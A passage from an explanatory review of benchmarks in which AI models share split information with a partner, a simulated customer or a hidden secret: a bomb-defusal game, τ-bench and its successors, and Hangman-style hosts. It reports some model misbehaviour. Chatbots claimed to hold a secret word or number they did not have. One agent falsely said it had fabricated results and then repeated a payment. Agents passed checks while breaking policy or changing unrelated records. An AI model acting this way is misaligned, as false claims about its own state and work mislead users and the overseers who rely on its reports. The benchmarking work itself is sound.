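### One player with the bomb and the manual

If messages between the players cause the errors, a single model with both the bomb and the manual should do much better. Parekh and colleagues tested this on the same single-module bombs with the clock stopped. They also gave a single model the bomb without the manual, to see how much it already knew.

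| Model | With a copy of itself | Alone, with the manual | Alone, without the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 40.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 34.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 12.7% | 11.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 12.7% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.9% | 24.5% | 11.8% |
| Average | 24.4% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Parekh and colleagues compare single players' 25.1% success rate with the 20.9% average for all 25 pairings, and conclude that communication is itself a source of error. But that average includes pairs in which a strong model had a weak partner. Single players beat pairs of identical models by only 0.7 points, or four bombs out of 550. Qwen did much better alone, Gemini and GPT-5.2 did worse, and the other two hardly changed.

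The overall difference is small, but the differences on individual modules are larger. Without a partner, success on Wires rose from 48% to 70%, since the player could both read the rule and see the wires. Success on Memory fell from 44% to 24%. A Defuser with a partner has to report each stage, which leaves a written record for later, whereas a player alone may never write it down. The messages could serve the same purpose as the written belief states in the bomb search.

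Giving a single player everything it needed did not improve results on Simon Says, Maze and Wire Sequence, where it averaged 2%, 2% and 0%. The main difficulty in these modules is therefore seeing, tracking and acting.

### Playing from memory

The single player without a manual succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a program that chose random actions. Parekh and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the models had memorised rules from the game, whose manual is on a public website. A large web archive that developers often use to train models has included that site since 2016. When asked how to solve each module, all five models gave plausible instructions.

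The prompt for this test told the model to use its knowledge of the game, while the prompts for the two-player games told models to ignore it. The 16.9% therefore measures how well models do when told to use what they remember, and they may use less of it in an ordinary game. They still use some. In one keypad game, Sonnet, as the Defuser, tried to explain why the Expert's answers differed from the manual it remembered.

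Random play is also too weak a comparison for some modules. A Wires module has three to six wires, and the bomb survives two strikes. A player who knew none of the rules could cut three different wires in turn and find the right one at least half the time. The random program solved only 13.8% of these bombs because it wasted many of its actions. The models averaged 48% without the manual, which is no better than methodical guessing. GPT-5.2's result is more convincing evidence of memory, since it solved all ten bombs.

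The result was different in a test that allowed only one attempt at each question. Parekh and colleagues described a module's state in words and asked the models to choose the correct action from several answers. Without the manual, the models averaged 22.0%, barely above the 21.3% expected from guessing. Only Gemini, at 36.5%, was clearly better. The researchers suggest that seeing a module helps a model remember the module's rule. Models may also benefit in the game from trying something and seeing what happens.

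### COMMA, the turn-based forerunner

Changing the manual is a more direct way to rule out memory. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) uses ten puzzles inspired by the same game, with most of the rules rewritten. One model sees an image of the puzzle and the other has the manual. They take turns with no countdown, and a game ends after ten turns or three mistakes. Most pairs of models played 100 versions of every puzzle, while o4-mini played 30 and the human player 10. The score gives credit for partial progress.

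| Player with the puzzle | Player with the manual | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the researchers | GPT-4o | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 41.7% |
| Random actions | – | 18.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT | LLaVA-CoT | 15.0% |

In COMMA, random play solved 57% of the wire puzzles, which shows that guessing can often succeed when every available action is useful.

LLaVA-CoT did worse than random play, even though it was trained to reason in steps. Ossowski and colleagues found that such models tried to solve the puzzle alone instead of asking for the information they lacked, and suggest that training had taught the models to expect the prompt to contain everything they need. The human score comes from the people who designed the puzzles, so it is probably higher than a newcomer's would be.

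Here too, GPT-4o did worse when it could see only the latest message. Its overall score fell from 41.7% to 36.2%, and its maze score fell from 33% to 3%. Most models stopped improving after four or five turns, while the human players kept improving.

COMMA also includes facts that one player should keep to itself. In a puzzle about a cash machine, the player at the machine is told not to reveal the PIN or balance to the Expert. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 often revealed them anyway. o4-mini kept them private more reliably but completed the task less often. In GPTNT, the Defuser has nothing to keep private, so saying too much only wastes time.

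### Limits of the GPTNT results

Parekh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, the long private reasoning that many models can produce before they answer. In early trials, it used more than 4,000 tokens per turn and took about a minute, while missions last three to five minutes. The models could instead write brief thoughts, with a combined limit of 1,000 tokens for thoughts and action.

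Limiting reasoning is sensible in real time, but the same limit applied with the clock stopped, when longer reasoning would have used no game time. The 24.4% is therefore not the most these models could achieve with unlimited time to think. The limit also makes it harder to attribute the failures to a lasting weakness in state tracking, because reasoning before each command greatly reduced such errors in the file-archiving test.

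Each pair attempted each mission only once, so the scores for individual models and modules are uncertain. The evidence of failure in real time is somewhat stronger for Qwen, which tried the easiest mission 50 more times and never completed it. In some games, content filters refused messages about a bomb. The program then asked the player to rephrase, which used up a turn.

The human pairs are not an exact comparison for the models. They spoke aloud, could interrupt each other, and could discuss one mission before starting the next. The models had other advantages, such as an exact record of the conversation and the ability to send an unusual keypad symbol as a text character. The human results do show that beginners can complete some of the missions in the time allowed, which is what Parekh and colleagues wanted to establish.

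The choice of models most limits what the results mean now. Parekh and colleagues deliberately used mid-sized versions, which are faster and cheaper than the largest ones, and developers have since released much stronger models. The five tested don't include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which made so much progress on text adventures. Other researchers can add newer models, because GPTNT's public code comes with a repository for submitted results. They can also make the bombs harder, since the ten missions stop at level 3 of 7 and fans of the game keep inventing new modules. Parekh and colleagues also suggest randomising the rules in the manual, which would make a remembered copy useless.

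## Customer-service tasks with a hidden database and a simulated customer

Customer-service tests, like the bomb game, divide information between two parties, in this case an agent and a customer. The bomb game tests both players, but customer-service tests evaluate only the agent. The customer is a simulated user, and its mistakes can affect the agent's score.

In τ-bench, the agent works for an invented shop or airline. Yao and colleagues filled the shop's database with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Of the agent's 15 tools in the shop, six read the database, seven change it, one does arithmetic and one transfers the customer to a human. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and more complicated rules. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

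The agent's prompt contains the company's policy. For example, customers can exchange an item only after the order is delivered, and only for another version of the same product. The tools enforce some rules, for instance by refusing a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself. A passenger's free checked bag allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters.

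The customer's private instructions give its identity, its goal and sometimes its mood. One customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the episode by writing a stop marker.

### An exchange from first message to final database

In this invented example, order 17 contains a white lamp and a one-litre kettle, both delivered. The customer's instructions are to exchange the lamp for a black one and the kettle for the 1.5-litre version, mention the lamp first, ask what the exchange costs, and pay by credit card. As in τ-bench's shop, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing an order, and it can use the exchange tool only once per order.

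| Information | Agent | Simulated customer | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy | has it from the start | learns only what the agent mentions | doesn't use it |
| customer's instructions | never sees them | has them from the start | doesn't use them |
| database | sees what the tools return | learns only what the agent mentions | has the final version |
| tool calls | makes them | never sees them | has only their effect on the database |
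| correct final database and required figures | never sees them | never sees them | has them from the start |

An annotator worked out the correct result in advance from the policy and the customer's instructions, so a short program can do the scoring without referring to either.

| Step | What happens | What the agent knows | What the customer knows | Order status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
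| 1 | The customer asks to exchange the white lamp for a black one. | one of the two requests | both requests, but not the one-exchange rule | delivered |
| 2 | The agent looks up the customer, the order and the lamps. | the order's contents; the black lamp costs the same | nothing new | delivered |
| 3 | The agent offers the black lamp, explains the one-exchange rule and asks about other items. | nothing new | the rule | delivered |
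| 4 | The customer asks for the larger kettle and the cost. | both requests | nothing new | delivered |
| 5 | The agent looks up the kettles, quotes $6.50 and asks for confirmation and a payment method. | the cost | the cost | delivered |
| 6 | The customer agrees and chooses the card. | all it needs | nothing new | delivered |
| 7 | The agent calls the exchange tool with both items. | the call worked | nothing new | exchange requested |
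| 8 | The agent reports the exchange and the customer ends the episode. | nothing new | the exchange is under way | exchange requested |

If the agent had exchanged only the lamp at step 3, it could not have exchanged the kettle later. The tool accepts only orders whose status is "delivered", and the first exchange changes that status. GPT-4o made this mistake in one of Yao and colleagues' tasks. The simulated customer had no information about the rule and agreed to the first exchange.

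### Scoring by the final database

An episode scores 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise it scores 0. In the example, the exchange of both items must be the only change to the database, and the text "6.50" must appear somewhere in the agent's messages. The agent can look up any number of records and otherwise word its messages in any way.

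The scorer compares the whole database, so it also detects unwanted changes, such as a new delivery address. It can't detect whether the customer agreed first, because an agent that quoted $6.50 and charged the card without waiting for an answer would leave the same database as one that waited for the customer to agree. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an episode can score 1 and still break the policy in this way.

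The method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If the customer's instructions don't mention a payment method, the customer might choose a card in one run and a gift card in the next. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved. Still, of the 40 failed GPT-4o conversations they read, four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

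In just over half of the other 36, the agent got a detail wrong, such as the version of a product or the total price. In a quarter it chose the wrong kind of action, often because it had misunderstood a rule, and in the rest it completed only part of the request. Removing the shop's policy from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's success on shop tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, removing the policy cut its success from 33.2% to 10.8%.

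### The chance of succeeding every time

A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. With six successes in eight attempts, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes. So pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, would be 1 here, because any four of these attempts include at least two successes.

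The pass^8 for a whole test is the average over its tasks, so it depends on how the successes are distributed among them. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^8 of 50%, while one that solves every task half the time has a pass^8 of 0.4%. In June 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or never.

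### A customer who can act

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a phone company whose customers also have 30 tools for inspecting and changing their own phones, while the agent has 13 tools for working with the company's records.

A program builds the phone tasks by combining faults, such as airplane mode left on. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that fix it and a check that it is gone. The program confirms that applying all the fixes solves the combined task and that applying only some of them does not. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and selected 114. The score depends only on whether the final state passes the checks, for example whether the phone has service, so an unnecessary change elsewhere in the customer's account could go unnoticed.

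In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty came from dealing with the customer by giving the agent all the tools, including the customer's, and a written summary of the problem. The success rate rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. The summary also told the agent what would count as success, so some of the gain may come from a clearer description of the task. In the bomb game, by contrast, models did hardly any better without a partner.

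When the agent worked with a customer, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Having all the tools itself helped the agent less on these tasks than on shorter ones, so guiding the customer was not the only difficulty.

The customer's personality also affected how well agents did. Some tasks specify a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and others a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing. Agents usually did better with the administrator. When the task specified no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

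### Milestones and side effects

Scoring only the final state ignores the order of events. *ToolSandbox* (2024) adds *milestones*, events that must happen during the episode, and *minefields*, events that must not. Some milestones must occur in a fixed order. In one example, the agent must look up a contact before sending that person a message. The test has 1,032 cases and 34 tools.

In the lamp and kettle example, a milestone requiring the customer's agreement before the exchange would catch an agent that didn't wait for an answer. The test's designers have to anticipate each event that needs a milestone, and avoid requiring steps that a good agent could skip.

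AppWorld, built by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues in 2024, focuses on *side effects*, changes that the task did not call for. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks and simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The agent operates the apps by writing code, typically about 50 lines per task, and has no customer to talk to. Handwritten checks then examine the final database. Some of them look for side effects, according to *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the test on customer-records software.

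An agent that pays a friend the right amount but also deletes an unrelated email would pass a check on the payment alone. τ-bench's comparison of the whole database would catch the deletion, but it only works for tasks with one correct outcome. AppWorld's checks can accept several correct outcomes and still catch the deletion.

### Errors by the simulated customer

All the tests with a simulated customer assume that the customer follows its instructions. Barres and colleagues had annotators check this in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of phone conversations. Most errors were harmless, but at least one made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of phone conversations.

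The simulated phone probably explains the lower rate in the third setting. A customer who has to report the signal strength can read it from the phone, whereas one with only a written description may have to make it up.

### People in place of the simulated customer

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o, which had earlier attempted every shop task five times with a simulated customer. The researchers chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Each participant received written instructions for four tasks and chatted with the agent. Participants were grouped by country, dialect and age, and most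 groups had about 40 people.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is fairly close to its 50% average with simulated customers, which results from how the researchers chose the tasks. The gaps were larger at individual difficulty levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs. The average gap across the six levels, weighted by the number of conversations, was 15.1 percentage points.

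Some of that gap would probably appear even in a second round with simulated customers. An agent that solves a task a third of the time will fail five times in a row about 13% of the time, so the tasks in the bottom group may be more solvable than they look. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%, although each level has only three tasks. The scores also depend on how well the participants played their part, since the agent fails if a person forgets to mention one of the requests.

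The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. A test with one simulated customer produces a single score, so it can't measure differences between groups.

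The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent's success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap that might be mistaken for a difference between agents.

### Uncooperative customers

Simulated customers are also more polite than people, and they ask more questions. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that can be difficult in four ways. They took these from marketing research and records of real chatbot conversations.

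| Behaviour | What the simulated customer does |
|---|---|
| Unavailable service | asks for something the tools can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option |
| Tangents | chats about unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them |
| Impatience | becomes abusive, makes threats or demands speed after a failure or delay |
| Incomplete messages | writes "Book train, 2" or sends "I want to res" by accident |

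A difficult customer might fail to state its request, which would make it impossible for the agent to succeed. To prevent this, a second model tracks which facts the customer has given and makes sure it gives the rest before the conversation ends. Another model checks the finished dialogue, and the program discards and reruns any dialogue in which something essential is missing.

Shim and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on 89 booking tasks from the older MultiWOZ collection and 157 tasks from τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. They left out the eight τ-bench tasks where the right response is to transfer the customer to a human, because agents often did that anyway when a customer was difficult and would have scored points for giving up.

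Agents succeeded significantly less often with uncooperative customers. Requests for unavailable services lowered the scores of all five models. Those requests and incomplete messages led agents to use their tools poorly, while tangents and impatience disrupted the conversation. Shim and colleagues also trained small models on cooperative customers, as a company might before deploying an agent. The models improved much less with difficult customers than with cooperative ones. The simulator always gives the agent all the facts it needs, so missing information can't explain these failures.

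### Limiting what the simulated customer can see

A simulated customer can also make an agent's work too easy, for instance by revealing facts that the agent should have asked for. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a system that restricts the simulated customer to text a real customer could see. The simulated customer receives its private instructions and the messages it exchanges with the agent, but not the agent's tool calls, tool results or reasoning. τ-bench also hides tool calls from its simulated customer, but Thinkingbox adds stricter rules about what the customer can say.

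The simulated customer's first message is always the same, word for word. The customer reveals other facts from its private instructions only when the agent asks for them, such as its name and email address when it wants a membership upgrade. It must copy names, numbers and dates exactly from its instructions or the conversation, and it writes "I don't know" if it can't answer a question. Its prompt contains its secrets throughout the conversation, so it doesn't have the problem of a model that must invent a secret and keep it.

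Li, Ko and colleagues tested whether the simulated customer followed its instructions. They used two language models to check 19,390 of its messages, and the models flagged 6.33% for a contradiction or for an important claim that neither the instructions nor the conversation supported. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 unflagged ones. They agreed that all 60 unflagged messages had no problem, but they agreed with only about half of the flags. If the same proportions hold for all the messages, the true rate is closer to 3%.

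The rate of flags depended heavily on the agent, at 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% with GPT-5.2. Even if many of the flags are wrong, agents tested with the same simulator may not get equally accurate customers.

### Twenty attempts at each task

Thinkingbox has 507 tasks in five kinds of business: a shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and internal support at a bank and at a consulting firm. The scorer compares the final database with the correct one, as in τ-bench. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example to ensure it reveals nothing confidential. In the other 477, an agent that made the right change but described it wrongly could still pass.

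Scoring these tasks reliably requires checking the database. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had used a tool that changes records, so a scorer that looked only for those two signs would have passed them. In 43% of the failures, the database contained an unwanted extra change.

Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. The table shows results from autumn 2026 for five of them.

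| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is much more consistent. Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks every time and never solved 147, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A company could find out which requests Astra handles and send the rest to a person, but it would rarely know in advance whether Kimi-K3 would handle a request. Kimi-K3 also solved at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, so most of those tasks are possible, and Astra must be failing them in some consistent way.

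With 20 attempts per task, τ-bench's formula for pass^20 gives the share of tasks that a model solved every time. This share is 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. Li, Ko and colleagues instead define pass^k as (c/n)^k, because τ-bench's estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Their formula gives higher scores. For six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 0.32 with their formula and 0.21 with τ-bench's. Pass^k figures from different tests are therefore not always comparable.

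### Combined checks in CRM-Agent-Bench

*CRM-Agent-Bench*, in a version dated 2 December 2026, checks both the final state and the steps that led to it. It has 555 tasks in nine business areas, including payments, travel and IT support. A task can specify which tools the agent must call, with which details and in which order. It can also specify what the final records should contain, what the agent must tell the customer, and what the agent must not do or change. The agent must pass every check the task specifies.

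One of its example conversations shows why checking a list of required steps is not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to process a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, add 155 loyalty points and record the transaction, and it did all four correctly. The simulated customer then asked for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't supplied. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier results, and later ran the whole payment again. It had made every required call in the right order and correctly reported 155 points. Only the check on the final balance failed, because the account now had 310 points.

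Only 200 of the 555 tasks include a check on stored records, so a similar duplicate could go undetected in many of the others. An agent can also pass the checks on prohibited behaviour by doing nothing. On the 165 tasks with these checks, the agents avoided everything prohibited in 91.2% of attempts but completed the whole task in only 66.8%.

The sixteen agents scored between 64.3% and 83.6% in the first round. Three rounds give a better idea of their reliability.

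| Agent | Average of three rounds | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% |

Claude Opus 5 scores about 17 points higher here than on Thinkingbox, which requires more work per task and compares the whole database every time. The sixteen agents include no GPT-6 model, and all ran at a low reasoning setting, so the best score possible in December 2026 may be higher. Of the nine areas, every agent scored lowest on customer support, where the average was 56%.

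The simulated customer caused problems here too. In an earlier run outside the ranking, a customer wanted to know the status of an order. Grok 4.6, the agent, asked for a PIN. The customer's instructions did not include one, so the simulator made one up, and the agent tried it 18 times. The agent also looked up the order and found that it had arrived, but never told the customer before the episode ran out of time.

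To measure how much the simulator affects the scores, the researchers ran six agents with GPT-6 Luna as the customer and again with Claude Haiku 5.5, three times each. No agent's average moved by more than two percentage points, far less than the nine points that Seshadri and colleagues found on τ-bench. Results on single tasks were less stable, with 7% to 14% changing when the simulator changed, though 5% to 10% also changed between rounds with the same simulator. This comparison involves only language models, so it can't show whether the agents would do as well with people.

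## A secret kept by the language model itself

A language model that hosts a game of Hangman has to make up its own secret, whereas a simulated customer's secrets are written in its prompt. The model chooses a word, keeps it from the player and uses it to answer each guessed letter. The word is a state variable that should stay the same for the whole episode, but no program stores it.

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models can play this role. The player, a simple program with six lives, first asks the model to choose an English word privately. After each guess, the model has to show the pattern of letters and blanks, the lives left and the letters guessed so far. A reasoning model can pick a word in its private reasoning before its first reply, but once the chat interface discards that reasoning, the model has only the visible conversation.

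In November 2025, they saw this happen in Gemini 3, whose app displays a summary of the model's reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the secret word as GALAXY. The player then asked whether it contained an A. On the second turn, the summary gave JUNGLE instead, and Gemini replied that there was no A. Both words have six letters, so nothing in the visible game looked wrong. ChatGPT and Claude also answered the question as if they had a word. When the player asked whether the word was written down anywhere, all three models admitted that they didn't have one.

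### Two requirements that conflict

Baldelli and colleagues argue that no host can play properly if its replies depend only on the visible conversation. They set two requirements:

- The transcript must not settle the secret. Until the guesses themselves narrow the choice to one word, at least one other word must fit everything the host has said.
- Every reply must fit one fixed secret.

In symbols, Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation before turn t, xₜ is the player's new guess, and R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ) is the correct reply if the secret is s. The host draws its reply yₜ from a probability distribution π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), which is not conditioned on s.

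Suppose the player has guessed E, T, A and O, and the pattern is now "– O – – E T". The argument goes as follows.

1. ROCKET and HORNET both fit the transcript.
2. The player guesses K. The correct reply for ROCKET puts a K in the fourth place. The correct reply for HORNET is that there is no K.
3. The host receives the same transcript and the same guess whichever word it chose at the start, so the probabilities of its possible replies are also the same.
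4. A host that chose ROCKET must show the K with probability 1, and a host that chose HORNET must show it with probability 0. One distribution cannot do both.

Replying at random does not help, because the reply would sometimes be wrong for either word. If the host wrote its word into the conversation to read back later, the player would see the word too.

### Hosts that meet both requirements without a memory

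The proof has a gap. A host could recompute the word at every turn from the opening message, using a fixed procedure that always gives ROCKET. Its replies would always fit ROCKET, and the transcript would leave HORNET possible under the rules of the game. This host would meet both requirements as written, although it has access only to the visible conversation. Step 3 compares it with a host that chose HORNET after the same opening message, but no such host exists.

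The result therefore needs the further assumption that the secret could have been different with the same transcript. This holds if the host picks its word at random. Alternatively, one could say that the opening message already determines the word for anyone who can repeat the calculation with a copy of the model, in which case the first requirement would fail.

Real models partly resemble this host, because they choose some secrets more often than others. Baldelli and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B most often chose "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B most often chose "python". They also note that a model that always takes the most probable next token would choose the same secret every time it was given the same prompt.

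An older test shows how such a preference can look like memory. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate runs, 200 for each number, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has chosen a number before the question, its rates of answering "yes" to the ten questions must add up to 1. Eleven of the models answered "no" to almost every number, so their sums were below 0.05.

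The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a nearly correct sum of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, but this was largely luck, since its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. It answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, and in about 90% when the researchers reduced the randomness of its output. It seems to have judged each time whether the number was a likely choice.

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes another host that needs no memory. In its game, Bulls and Cows, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check after every answer which still fit.

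A host without a number could draw one at random from those that still fit its earlier answers, score the player's guess against it, and draw again on the next turn. It would never contradict itself. In 300 simulated games, players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against a host that chose its number at the start. At the end of the game, some number fits every answer, so this host also satisfies the second requirement in hindsight. But its secret was not fixed from the start, and the player cannot tell.

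A dishonest host could exploit this by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers still possible. In the simulations, such a host lengthened games to an average of 8.37 guesses without ever contradicting itself.

### Contradictions during play

Keeping every answer consistent with all the earlier ones is difficult. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 52% of games after four turns and in 79% after five. A host that took them into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

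ChatGPT Voice played five number-guessing games on 26 November 2026. In every game, it said it had picked a number and then contradicted itself, for the first time between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that two of the digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it named one in four games, and each contradicted most of its earlier answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten.

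Contradictions alone do not prove that the secret was missing, because a host with a real number could also miscount the digits. Huang and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a game where a model thinks of an object and answers questions such as whether it is heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through 250 questions without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. This rose only to 27.5% when the researchers told it the object at every question and gave it the correct order of all the objects by size, weight and so on. Since most games still failed when the model was given the secret, a lost secret cannot be the main explanation.

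### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it requires no scoring or comparison. After four turns of Hangman, a program copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the player asks the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, the player asks whether the word is a particular candidate, and the model may answer only "yes" or "no". The five candidates are the revealed word and four other words that fit the same letters. No branch contains the answers given in another.

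If the pattern is "– O – – E T" and the word contains no A, the alternatives to ROCKET might be POCKET, HORNET, BONNET and FORGET. The table shows one way to pass and three ways to fail.

| Question in the branch | Consistent | Over-confirmation | State substitution | All denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the word? | ROCKET | ROCKET | ROCKET | ROCKET |
| Is it ROCKET? | yes | yes | no | no |
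| Is it POCKET? | no | yes | no | no |
| Is it HORNET? | no | no | yes | no |
| Is it BONNET? | no | no | no | no |
| Is it FORGET? | no | no | no | no |

A further kind of failure is *leakage*, in which the model writes the secret in the visible conversation before the player asks for it.

The Bulls and Cows host that draws at random would usually fail this test, because it would draw its secret again in each branch. The host that always recomputes ROCKET would pass, so passing shows that the model's secret is stable but not that the model stored it.

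The same test works for a medical exercise. The model chooses an illness and answers a trainee doctor's yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The rival candidates are other illnesses that fit the same answers. A student might practise diagnosis with a chatbot and never notice that the patient's illness kept changing.

### Private notes and kept reasoning

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models with several kinds of memory, for 50 episodes each. A *private working memory* is a short text that the model can read at every turn and the player cannot see. In one design, the model decides when to update this text. In another, the program calls the model a second time after every reply to rewrite it. The second call includes the model's reasoning from that turn, so the secret gets into the memory before the reasoning disappears. The table gives the percentage of consistent episodes.

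| Task | Memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | none | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman | all earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman | notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Hangman | notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Medical | none | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Medical | all earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
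| Medical | notes, updated when the model chooses | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Medical | notes, rewritten every turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

In one Hangman game, the notes recorded the secret word "planet", the letters guessed, the pattern and the five lives left. A word that the model invented and never said appears nowhere in the transcript, unlike the observations in the bomb-search agents' notes.

This explains why four existing memory systems did no better than plain models at Hangman, with scores from 0% to 14%. They store and retrieve parts of the visible conversation. In one game, for example, a system called Mem0 had recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter H, but it had no record of the word.

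Mem0 did reach 50% on the medical task with GPT-OSS 120B, which is harder to explain. That model often chose sarcoidosis, so it may have given the same answer in several branches without remembering anything.

Without a stored secret, models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the medical task, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Qwen3 32B tended to name the illness during the medical conversation, which would explain its low medical scores with every kind of memory, since storing a secret does not stop a model from saying it. Baldelli and colleagues attribute this tendency to training that rewards openness and helpfulness, but they did not test that explanation.

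The gap between plain models and models with notes does not depend on when the conversation forks. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the Hangman test with GPT-OSS 120B, forking after two, four, six or eight turns. The plain model scored 8% to 18%, and the version with notes scored 96% to 98%. The version that kept all its reasoning scored 94% to 100%, compared with 82% in the main experiment, which shows how much a result from 50 episodes can vary.

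The impossibility argument doesn't apply to a model with either kind of memory, because its replies no longer depend only on what the player can see. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, newer Claude models now keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI now lets developers pass reasoning on to later turns. This helps only if the model writes its secret in the reasoning. In the November 2025 games, ChatGPT produced no reasoning for Hangman, so keeping its reasoning would not have helped.

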